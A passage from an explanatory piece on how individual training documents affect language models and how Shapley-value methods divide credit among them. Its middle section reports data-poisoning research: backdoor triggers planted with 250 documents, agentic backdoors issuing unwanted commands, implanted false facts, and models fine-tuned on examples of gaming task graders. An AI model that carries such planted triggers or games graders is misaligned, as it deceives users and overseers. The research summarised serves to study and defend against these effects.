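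Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of adding documents by retraining a model. They repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, after replacing 0.135% of the tokens with documents of their own. They chose these documents by coin flip, one from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The control was the institute's original run, which used the same data in the same order except for the replaced tokens.

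Training on a new document once made its text only slightly more predictable. On average, log-probability rose 0.0221 per token more for the inserted document than for its partner, making each token about 2.2% more likely. For scientific papers, the difference was 0.0232. But papers left out of training also gained 0.0421 per token over the control run, apparently because the model had trained on so many other papers. Similar documents together therefore raised a paper's predictability more than the paper itself did.

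Repeating a document can give it much more influence. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.73 per token for papers that appeared 32 times in the training data. But the experiment measured how well the model predicted a document's own text. The effect on answers to users' questions is presumably smaller in most cases.

Sindlinger and colleagues found only a small drop in factual accuracy after filtering their general corpus, but the set of facts answered correctly changed more than that drop suggests. Their figures imply that the full model correctly answered about 113 of the 601 facts that the corpus supported. The filtered model got 52 of those wrong, but it also got about 30 right that the full model had missed.

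Some of that turnover is probably chance. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a model retrained from a new random starting point, with nothing removed, answered only about 86% of the facts selected on the first model. The study also found that the documents whose removal mattered most were mostly not those annotated as stating the facts. Some of these documents taught the general pattern of an answer, such as the kind of word that completes a certain type of statement.

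A model can learn even the exact wording of a work from many documents. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) uses the term "corpus footprint" for all the documents and passages that can help a model reproduce a work. Passages matching one work appeared in at least 147 documents, because people copy, quote and discuss well-known works. Deleting only the original would leave most of that footprint in place.

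## How few documents can change what a model does?

Researchers can test how much a few documents matter by adding some to a training set and observing the trained model. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to teach a model a new behavior, but the behavior was simple and appeared only after a rare phrase. Lasting changes in how a model handles ordinary subjects have taken far more text, or text that came late in training.

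### The number of planted documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions. The researchers used perplexity to measure the gibberish that followed the trigger phrase. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it is high for text that looks random. An increase of 50 after the phrase meant noticeably garbled output. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100, no model reliably learned to produce gibberish after the phrase.

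The effect has a threshold. In plots published by Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, the perplexity of the two largest models changed little until they had trained on about 100 to 125 planted documents, and that of the smallest until about 150 to 250. Perplexity then rose steeply and leveled off. With 500 planted documents, the leave-one-out effect of each (the change from removing only that document) would therefore be close to zero, although together they are the only cause of the behavior.

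The amount of ordinary text made surprisingly little difference. For the two smaller models, the behavior appeared after roughly the same number of planted documents whether the researchers halved or doubled the training set. In fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small dataset, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also barely changed the effect of a given number of planted ones.

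A likely reason is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger phrase, so they don't teach the model what should follow it. Ordinary text does counteract damage to a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on text with a controlled share ε of corrupted tokens. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text was approximately Cεᵃ, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a were 1, doubling the corpus would halve the damage from a fixed number of bad documents.

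Anthropic cautions that the fixed number may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviors, such as writing insecure code. Apparently nobody has tested it on models above 13 billion parameters. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 29 times as many, and it was pretrained on 58 times as much text as the largest model in Souly's experiment.

### After further training

Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, which can weaken the effect of earlier documents. Souly and colleagues planted a behavior in a partly trained model that made it switch from English to German, and the behavior slowly faded as they continued training on clean text. They did not test whether planted behaviors survive post-training, and the results of later studies conflict.

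In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. For each pair of companies, they used 40 short texts, repeated often enough to make up a chosen share of the pretraining tokens. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a statement favoring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table gives the increase in this rate over an unmodified model, in percentage points, before and after clean instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to answer requests.

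| Parameters | Planted share of tokens | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

For the larger model, 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly's 250 documents contained. That much text shifted the preference by 11 points, and a hundred times as much added only another 8. But instruction tuning removed most of the shift, and at the higher dose it removed a larger proportion in the larger model.

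Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with size for a triggered behavior. They planted text in the pretraining data of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then used clean post-training to turn each model into a software agent. When planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, the agents still issued an unwanted command after the trigger, and the largest did so most often. With only 2,500 planted documents, the largest agent issued the command for 1.4% of test prompts, counting any prompt where it did so at least once in 32 attempts. That figure comes from a single training run, but it suggests that 250 documents would do little to produce a behavior that has to survive post-training.

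Later training may remove a planted behavior mainly when the training contradicts that behavior. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a planted trigger made a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, but the trigger stopped working after clean training on preferences for harmless answers. The same kind of preference training left the behavior planted by Hu and colleagues almost unchanged, presumably because the preferences were unrelated to it.

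### Implanted facts

A false fact usually has more competition than a trigger phrase, because other documents state the truth. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used 10,000 documents per fact for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Fewer documents might be enough in both cases.

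Models learned plausible falsehoods well. They used them in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven after training on the wrong baking temperature, and usually defended them in a debate. Falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as an error when the researchers had it criticize a text.

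Slocum and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements in a smaller model. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but they missed three of the five invented events dated shortly before the model's original training data ended and all of those dated after, which no earlier document could contradict. This fits the idea that an implanted fact has to compete with existing documents. But the later events were also more believable to begin with, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

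Sutradhar and Roger varied the number of documents, but they were testing a general habit and not the implanting of a particular fact. They wanted a model that would treat any claim in a special tag in its prompt as its own knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false facts, with the relevant fact in the tag before each document, and then tested it on 80 other false facts. The last column gives the share of responses that acted on the new fact without citing the prompt:

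| Documents per fact | Documents in total | Acted on a new fact |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 8% |
| 1 | 40 | 21% |
| 10 | 400 | 21% |
| 100 | 4,000 | 28% |
| 500 | 20,000 | 32% |

The paper's text gives 8% as the result for one document per fact, but its table shows that 8% is the original model's rate. Forty documents produced more than half the gain that 20,000 did. Variety seems to have mattered more than volume. In a separate test with 100 documents per fact, the rate on simple questions rose to 65% with 100 facts and 86% with 10,000.

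### Small sets at the end of training

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behavior far outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. Harmless data can also cause broad changes. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4.1 learned to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names. The model then answered other questions as if it were a person from the 19th century.

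Small training sets can also bring out useful abilities. LIMA (2023) turned a 65-billion-parameter text predictor into a capable assistant with 1,000 carefully chosen examples. s1 (2025) used 1,000 questions with worked reasoning to improve a 32-billion-parameter model's results in competition mathematics. Both models had already trained on more than a trillion tokens, so the examples probably taught them how to use what they had learned and added very little new mathematics. Developers in 2026 still use far larger sets, such as the 45 billion tokens in Olmo 3's post-training.

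The number of examples needed can also depend on what else is in the training set. Clarke and colleagues instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no words, but a model can pick up another model's habits from such lists if both started from the same parameters. After fine-tuning on 5,000 of them, a second copy never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. With this mixture, the second copy answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. With twenty times as many of Michael's lists but none from other users, it answered in German at most 4% of the time.

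Their explanation is that Michael's lists alone don't reveal whether the German habit goes with the name or with the task of continuing lists. The model tends to link it to the task, so the habit doesn't appear in conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the better predictor. In their simplified statistical model, the share of the habit that appears when a prompt mentions the name is

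L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)),

where p is the number of planted examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean task matches the planted one. The constants a and c express how strongly the model resists linking the habit to the task and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 planted examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. With the same clean examples but only 500 planted ones, L is 25%. In the experiment, too, the habit began to appear at about 500. The formula doesn't cover every case, since another model learned the habit from 50,000 planted examples with no clean ones.

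Mixing in normal examples also strengthened emergent misalignment. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of an assistant gaming the grading of small tasks, under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When a fifth of the 970 examples were of this kind and the rest were normal answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%. Testing the bad examples separately would therefore have underestimated their effect.

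### Planted and natural documents

The planted documents in these experiments have advantages that most web pages lack. A trigger phrase appears nowhere else, so no other text trains the model to continue it differently. The planted documents also all support the same behavior, which has much the same effect as repeating one document. Banaei and colleagues found that training on a new document once had little effect, while training on 32 copies had a large one. Fine-tuning examples also come last and often make up much of the data in their stage. In Slocum's runs, for example, half of the documents concerned a single false fact. An ordinary page typically shares its subject with many others, appears only a few times and is followed by much more training.

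The experiments show that a few planted documents can control a particular behavior, but they don't show that a few natural documents dominate a model. In Hu's models, the planted text accounted for all of one behavior but very little else, since the models scored about the same as unmodified ones on tests of general ability. The researchers chose a behavior and then wrote documents to produce it. Grosse and Ruis instead started with ordinary answers and traced their causes, and mostly found many documents with small effects.

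Some natural documents probably meet the same conditions. The few pages that describe an obscure person or a little-used programming library may largely determine a model's answers about that subject, although none of these experiments tested this. The examples that developers choose for fine-tuning are a clearer case, because the model trains on them last and they are usually consistent with one another.

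Even when a small set of documents clearly matters, it is hard to say how much of the result to attribute to it. LIMA's 1,000 examples would have been useless without pretraining. In the German experiment, neither Michael's 5,000 lists nor the 100,000 clean ones had any effect alone. Removing either group eliminates the German answers, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 72 percentage points, and the two add up to 144 points, twice the actual effect.

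## How does the Shapley value divide credit among documents?

The Shapley value credits a document with the effect of adding it, averaged over all the orders in which the documents could be added. This avoids two problems with the leave-one-out effect, which gives interchangeable documents no credit and gives each of several documents that work only together credit for the whole effect.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide what players in a cooperative game earn together. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied it to machine learning, as did *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019). Both treated pieces of training data as the players and the model's performance as the earnings. Jia and colleagues were building a market with a large American hospital, in which patients would submit medical records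 and analysts would pay to train models on them, so they needed a way to divide the payments among the patients.

### The formula and a first example

Imagine that documents join the training set one at a time in random order, and that a developer trains a new model from scratch after each arrival. The Shapley value of a document z is the average amount by which its arrival raises the utility V. For a full set D of n documents, it is

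φ(z) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S∪{z}) − V(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S of documents that doesn't include z, and |S| is the number of documents in S. The second bracket is what z adds to S. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the documents in S come before z. The number of sets doubles with each additional document, so nobody can compute the formula exactly for a real corpus.

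Suppose a training set has three documents. A and A′ are copies, and a model trained on either or both has a utility of 60. B always adds 30, so all three together are worth 90. There are six possible orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | A′ adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A′, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, B, A′ | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, A′ | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A′, A, B | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| A′, B, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
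| B, A′, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The leave-one-out effect is 0 for each of the two copies and 30 for the third document, which leaves 60 of the 90 points unassigned. The Shapley value divides those 60 points equally between the copies.

### Four conditions

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms for every utility function. Each axiom can be disputed when the players are documents.

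Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the full training set's improvement in utility over a model trained on nothing. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, consider this unnecessary in machine learning, since a developer who only wants to rank documents doesn't need the scores to add up to a particular total. Efficiency also assigns the entire improvement to the documents, although the developer's algorithms and computers contributed too.

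Symmetry requires two documents to get equal scores if they add the same amount to every set. A and A′ must therefore score the same even if A took a year of reporting and A′ is a copy of it. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) relaxes this condition by using only orderings in which original data comes before anything derived from it. A would then get 60 and A′ would get nothing, provided someone knew which came first.

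Under the null player condition, a document that adds no value to any set gets zero. A′ is not a null player, because it adds 60 whenever A is absent. But a document may get zero simply because the tests don't cover what the model learns from it, as with the pharmacist's transcript.

Additivity means that if the utility is a sum over several tests, a document's score is the sum of its scores on each test. This lets a developer value documents one test at a time. But additivity rules out a guaranteed minimum payment. With a minimum of 5, an author who earned 3 on each of two tests would get 10 if the developer paid for the tests separately and 6 if the developer paid for them together.

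Rejecting additivity isn't enough to avoid the Shapley value, however. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) derives it from symmetry, efficiency and one other condition: a player's score must not fall if what the player adds to every group stays the same or rises. A guaranteed minimum also violates this condition, because the money has to come from people whose contributions may not have changed.

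The Shapley value and the leave-one-out effect both satisfy the three conditions for equitable valuation that Ghorbani and Zou list, but only the Shapley value also satisfies efficiency, which their list omits. The three conditions therefore don't determine the Shapley formula up to a constant factor, contrary to what Ghorbani and Zou state.

### When only a group has an effect

Souly and colleagues made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase by planting 250 documents in their training data. In a simplified version, a training set has a utility of 1 if it contains at least 250 planted documents and 0 otherwise.

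Suppose a behavior appears only when the training data contains at least 250 planted documents. With exactly 250, removing any one eliminates the behavior, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 1, and the effects add up to 250 times the total. The Shapley value averages over every order in which the documents could be added. Only the last planted document added makes a difference, and each is equally likely to be last, so each gets 1/250 of the credit. With 500 planted documents, removing one changes nothing, so every leave-one-out effect is zero. The Shapley value gives each document 1/500, because the 250th one added produces the behavior and each is equally likely to be in that position.

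The Shapley value is based on equal division. As Young explains, any utility function is a sum of pieces, each of which counts only if every member of some group is present, and the Shapley value divides each piece equally among the group's members. In the first example, the pieces for A and A′ are worth 60 each, and the piece for the pair is worth −60 because the second copy adds nothing. A gets all of its own piece and half of the pair's, which is 60 − 30 = 30.

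A document can thus have a tiny score even though it belongs to a small group that is the only cause of a behavior. The 250 planted documents together receive all the credit for the gibberish, but none receives more than 0.4%. If the utility function covered 10,000 equally weighted behaviors, each planted document would receive 1/2,500,000 of the total credit. That would still be 40 times the average share in a corpus of 100 million documents, but a small estimation error could easily hide it.

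A developer also can't use Shapley values to predict what removing a group of documents will do. Any 250 of the 500 planted documents together get half of the credit, but the behavior remains after deleting them because the other 250 are enough to produce it, and it disappears if the developer deletes one more.

In real data, the values can be less concentrated than they first appear. Jia and colleagues estimated them for 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They called the values "approximately sparse", meaning that only a few images had significant values, but by their figures it took the top 367 images to reach half of the total.

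### Other ways to average

The Shapley value gives sets of every size the same total weight, which Kwon and Zou consider a mistake. In one experiment, they mislabeled 10% of 200 training examples. Correctly labeled examples clearly added more than mislabeled ones in small sets, but the difference was too small to detect in sets of more than about 150. Including those larger sets in the average therefore mostly adds noise.

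Without efficiency, other weights are possible. A semivalue is any rule that satisfies the other three conditions, and it is always a weighted average of added utility in which the weight of a set depends only on its size. The most common semivalues differ in how many of the other documents are typically present. Suppose each of the others is included with probability t, and the document's score is what it adds on average:

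| Rule | Value of t | Each copy, A or A′ | Each of 250 planted documents | Each of 500 planted documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Shapley | Any value from 0 to 1, equally likely | 30 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 30 | Almost 0 | 3.6% |
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | Random, usually small | 48 | Almost 0 | 0.1% |

The Banzhaf value gives every possible set the same weight, so most of the weight falls on sets with about half of the documents. Wang and Jia (2022) recommend it in *Data Banzhaf* because, of all semivalues, it tolerates the largest errors in measured utility before two documents can swap ranks. Beta Shapley draws t from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters. Setting both to 1 gives the ordinary Shapley value. Raising the first puts more weight on small sets, and raising the second brings the result closer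 to leave-one-out.

These alternatives can be useful for ranking documents but are awkward for dividing money. Beta Shapley assigns 126 points in the first example, where there are only 90 to divide. The Banzhaf value gives 500 planted documents almost 18 times the whole effect and 250 planted documents almost none of it, because half of 500 is enough to produce the behavior and half of 250 is not. It would give ten copies of A a total of only 1.2 of the 60 points they supply.

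Another weakness of all these scores is that they apply only to one fixed training set. A leaflet that is unique in a seller's collection may have many near-copies in a buyer's. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, therefore define a document's distributional Shapley value as its average Shapley value over random training sets of a chosen size m, all drawn from the same kind of data. They prove that this equals

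ν(z) = E[ V(S∪{z}) − V(S) ],

where E means the average over random samples S, whose size is equally likely to be any number from 0 to m − 1. This is a better guide to what the leaflet is worth to a typical buyer, but it doesn't measure what the leaflet contributed to a particular model. It also assumes that documents are independent draws, which is a poor description of the web, where pages copy one another.

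### Valuing whole sources

A developer can also treat each publisher or website as a single player. There are far fewer sources than documents, and contracts are usually with sources. Ghorbani and Zou valued the 22 health centers in their data this way. Nottingham's value for predicting colon cancer was negative, and they suspect this was because its patients were unusual. Age was the best predictor in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham, people with and without the disease were similar in age.

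The result can depend on how the documents are grouped. Suppose one publisher owns one copy of A and another owns two. If each publisher counts as one source, they get 30 points each. If the second publisher assigns its copies to two companies, there are three sources with 20 points each, so it gets 40. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. They prove that only one rule satisfies group versions of the four conditions and keeps a source's score the same however the other documents are grouped. That rule adds up the Shapley values of the source's individual documents. The two publishers then get 20 and 40 points whether or not the second one splits its copies. This removes the reward for creating companies, but owning more copies still earns more points.

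Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, derived an approximation for a source's value when the number of sources, I, is large:

φᵢ ≈ (nᵢ / n̄) × cᵢ × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I.

Here nᵢ is the amount of data from source i, n̄ is the average amount per source, and cᵢ measures how far the source differs from the rest in ways that affect the utility. Going from 100 sources to 1,000 reduces the value to about a seventh. But the derivation assumes that utility depends only on the mix of data, so doubling the data from every source leaves it unchanged. This assumption fails for pretraining, where more text usually helps, and for a planted behavior that needs a roughly fixed number of documents.

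### Is added utility a fair basis for credit?

Serrano's *Cooperative Games* (2007) presents the Shapley value as an answer to how people *should* divide what they earn together, based on the idea that those who contribute more to their groups should receive more. The main alternative is the core, the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving. In the example with A, A′ and B, the core is empty because A and A′ are each worth 60 points alone, but there are only 90 points to divide.

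But documents earn nothing without a developer. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, analyzed a similar case, in which peasants work a landlord's field. If the harvest grows in proportion to the number of peasants, the landlord's Shapley value is half the harvest. If we add the developer to our example as a fourth player, without whom the utility is zero, the developer gets 55 points, A and A′ get 10 each, and B gets 15. The documents' total falls from 90 to 35. The four conditions don't determine whether the developer should count as a player.

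The core is no longer empty in this version, but it gives A and A′ nothing, because the developer can always use the other copy. In a similar example from Shapley, one person owns a left glove, two others each own a right glove, and a pair is worth a dollar. Competition would drive the price of a right glove to zero, but the Shapley value gives each right-glove owner about 17 cents. Authors whose documents are interchangeable are in the same position as the right-glove owners. A developer could reasonably refuse to pay for a document it doesn't need, but if it refuses every such author in turn, nobody is paid for information the model needs.

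Critics can also object that the Shapley value averages over training sets that no developer would use. Lee and colleagues point out that language models produce meaningful results only when trained on large datasets, while the Shapley value gives considerable weight to small ones. A document's contribution to a corpus of a hundred pages seems a weak reason to pay its author.

All of these rules also require someone to choose the utility function. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) compares people's payouts under utility functions that differ in one design choice, such as how to handle very small training sets. Most people's payouts depended strongly on that choice. In the example with three documents, halving the weight of the questions that A answers would reduce A and A′ to 15 points each and raise B's share of the total from a third to a half.

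A developer that chooses the utility function can favor some contributors over others, although it can't save money by lowering every score if it pays from a fixed pool. Contributors would also have a conflict of interest if they made the choice, since each would prefer the tests on which their own documents help most.

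## Can Shapley values be computed for a language model?

Exact Shapley values are feasible for a language model only with about ten contributors and a model small enough to retrain hundreds of times. For individual pretraining documents, the most practical method is In-Run Data Shapley. Unlike exact Shapley values, it measures how much each document helped at the moment the model trained on it, in one particular run. For a handful of large sources in fine-tuning, there are methods that need less computation.

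### Subsets and samples

The Shapley formula uses the utility of every subset of the documents, and each non-empty subset needs its own trained model. For n documents, that means training 2ⁿ − 1 models. Nine documents require 511 models, 20 require about a million, and 40 require more than a trillion. In *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) note that exact computation is NP-hard in general, so a fast algorithm that works for every utility function is unlikely to exist.

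The usual alternative is permutation sampling, which averages each document's added utility over m random orders instead of all of them. Each order still requires a new model after every addition. According to Wu and colleagues, the error for one document is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where r is the width of the range that contains all the document's possible contributions. If the utility is accuracy and adding a document never lowers it, r is at most 1. An error of at most one percentage point (ε = 0.01) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) then takes about 18,400 orders. If a document could either raise or lower accuracy by the full 100 points, r would be 2 and the bound four times as high.

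An error of one percentage point is far too large for a large corpus. The values of a million documents sum to a total accuracy of at most 1, so their average is at most one millionth. To estimate a value of that size to within 10%, ε must be 10⁻⁷, and the bound rises to about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ orders, each requiring a million training runs. Estimating all million values to that precision at once takes only about five times as many orders, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of documents.

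The bound covers the worst case, so it often overstates the number of orders needed. If a document's contributions all fell within a range of 0.001, about 180 million orders would be enough, which is still infeasible. For some behaviors, though, r is 1. In the simplified version of Souly's experiment, for example, adding the 250th planted document raises the utility from 0 to 1.

Sampling can be imprecise even for small problems. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 random orders to estimate the values of 20 clothing images for a simple classifier, and repeated the calculation 50 times. They judged that the estimates for the same image varied too much for a data market. They propose sampling subsets of each size separately and taking more samples at the sizes where contributions vary most. This reduces the variance, but guaranteeing a given level of error takes roughly as many samples as before.

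Sampling is more realistic when the contributors are whole sources. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes sampling 64 random orders of the sources, training small stand-in models, and reusing stored results for subsets already tried. For 20 sources, that takes at most 1,280 training runs. But with r = 1, the bound for 64 orders guarantees only that the error is at most 0.17, or 17 percentage points of accuracy.

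### Dividing credit at every training step

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining by dividing the credit for each training step separately. The developer chooses validation text before training, and the model's loss on that text measures its performance. Each training step takes a small batch of documents and moves the parameters a short distance against the sum of their gradients. The players are the documents in the batch, and the utility of a subset is how much the validation loss would have fallen if only that subset had contributed to the step. A document's In-Run value is the sum of its Shapley values over all the steps that used it.

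Even a batch of 16 documents has 65,536 subsets, so the method approximates the change in loss with a Taylor expansion, which describes a function near a point by its derivatives there. Let g_z be the gradient of document z, g_v the gradient of the validation loss, and η the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. To first order, the document's value for the step is

η g_v · g_z.

In this approximation, a document adds the same amount whatever else is in the batch, so there is no need to average over subsets. The second-order version also includes H, the Hessian of the validation loss:

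η g_v · g_z − (η²/2) g_zᵀ H Σⱼ gⱼ,

where the sum covers every document in the batch. The new term accounts for overlap between documents, and the Shapley value divides each pair's overlap equally between them.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ, now at 5, and the validation loss is ½(θ − 3)². Then g_v is 2 and H is 1. The batch consists of two copies of a document with a gradient of 4, and the learning rate is 0.1. The step moves θ to 4.2 and reduces the loss by 1.28, from 2 to 0.72. The first-order formula gives each copy 0.8, or 1.6 in total, which is more than the actual reduction. The second-order formula subtracts 0.16 from each, leaving 0.64, exactly half of the reduction.

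Computing a separate gradient for every document would slow training considerably. But at a single token position, a layer's gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at its output. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore the product of two much shorter dot products, and ordinary training already computes the vectors involved. If the developer adds the validation text to each batch, the backward pass used to update the model also produces the first-order values. The second-order values need one more pass.

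Wang and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, on a version of the Pile, a public text collection, with the copyrighted content removed. Computing the first-order values added almost nothing to the training time, and computing the second-order values roughly doubled it. The first-order approximation of the change in loss at a single step was generally off by less than 10%, and the second-order one by less than 4%.

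Most sequences had values near zero for a given validation text, while a few had much higher values. When the team used the Pile's general validation set, about 16% of the sequences had negative second-order values. Some of these sequences were blank space or strings of meaningless numbers. A new model trained without the negative sequences reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps.

### Paraphrased text

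Wang and colleagues also tested whether a document contributes to text that doesn't copy it. They took three passages from the training data, had GPT-4 write texts that resembled each one to varying degrees, and used those texts as validation data. The table gives the average rank of the original passage among about 320,000 training sequences:

| Validation text | In-Run Data Shapley (second order) | Influence function | BM25 keyword search |
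|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the original passage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavier paraphrase | 32 | 39 | 1.6 |
| New text on a similar topic | 142 | 292 | 20,917 |

In one case, the original was a Wikipedia passage about a band recruiting new musicians, and the text on a similar topic was a story about a classical violinist who tries jazz. Keyword search did better on the heavier paraphrases, probably because they kept most of the names, but it was useless for the new texts. The influence function was a weak version that covered only the model's last layer.

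The researchers conclude that some data owners should receive royalties even when a model's output doesn't closely resemble their work. The experiment only weakly supports this conclusion. It used only three originals, and GPT-4, not the model under study, wrote the validation texts. A rank of 142 also means that 141 other sequences scored higher, and it doesn't measure how much the original contributed.

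### One run, one order

In-Run values depend on the order of the training data. If the two copies in the example arrive in consecutive steps, and the gradient is 4 both times, the first gets 0.72 and the second 0.56. In the GPT-2 experiment, average values shrank as training progressed. General web pages helped the model predict a mathematical text in the first few steps, but their values then briefly turned negative and ended near zero. An author would therefore earn less for a document that happened to come late.

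Wang and colleagues consider it an advantage that the values describe one specific model, because that is the model people use. But a developer choosing documents for the next model can't assume that the values from the last run still apply.

The method also ignores indirect effects. It calculates every step from the parameters that the full training run reached, so it misses how removing a document would have changed later steps. If an introductory text teaches the notation that makes a later textbook useful, the introductory text gets no credit for what the model learns from the textbook.

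Developers must choose the validation text before training, a limitation *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) also points out. To measure a document's value for anything the validation text doesn't cover, someone would have to repeat the run or approximate the values from saved copies of the model. Outsiders can't do either without the training data and a record of its order, so in practice only the developer can compute these values for a closed model.

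The formulas assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters directly against the gradient. Most language model developers use Adam or a similar optimizer, which rescales each parameter's step according to earlier gradients. Wang's team also used such an optimizer and applied the SGD formula as an approximation. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.11 between scores approximated this way and the contributions under Adam, and derived a version of the method for Adam.

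The first-order Shapley values are identical to the ideal form of TracIn, an earlier method that adds up gradient similarities over training. At that level of approximation, the Shapley axioms justify an existing score without changing it.

### Nearest-neighbor models

A nearest-neighbor classifier labels a new example by a vote among the K most similar training examples. It needs no training, and an additional example changes the result only if it is among the K closest. This makes exact Shapley values cheap. For K = 1, sort the n training examples from closest to farthest, and let cᵢ be 1 if the i-th has the right label and 0 otherwise. The farthest example gets cₙ/n, and working inward, each example's value is

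φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + (cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁)/i.

If the closest of three examples has the right label, the next has the wrong one and the farthest has the right one, their values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 1. Sorting the examples by distance takes most of the time, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of examples. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) tested its algorithms on up to 10 million examples.

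According to *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024), this method quickly became popular, and some researchers recommend it as the most practical one for large datasets. For a language model, however, it can only be a stand-in, because it can show which documents resemble a test question and carry the right label but not what the model learned from them.

Another approximation, FreeShap, avoids repeated fine-tuning. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) used it to value examples for fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on short classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

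### A few large sources

With few contributors, a developer can consider every subset if predicting the result of training on each one takes little compute. For pretraining, *ShapleyLaw* (2026) treats each language as a contributor. Exact values for K languages would require pretraining 2ᴷ − 1 models, so *ShapleyLaw* applies the In-Run method to each language's combined gradient, which needs only one run.

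Preference tuning has a different shortcut. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of post-training, the model trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and measures the change against a fixed reference model. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, consider a model that trains on one source after another, with the latest version as the new reference each time. If each stage finds the exact optimum, each source adds a fixed amount to an answer's log-probability, apart from a constant that is the same for all answers to that prompt. The score of an answer y after training on any set of sources S is then

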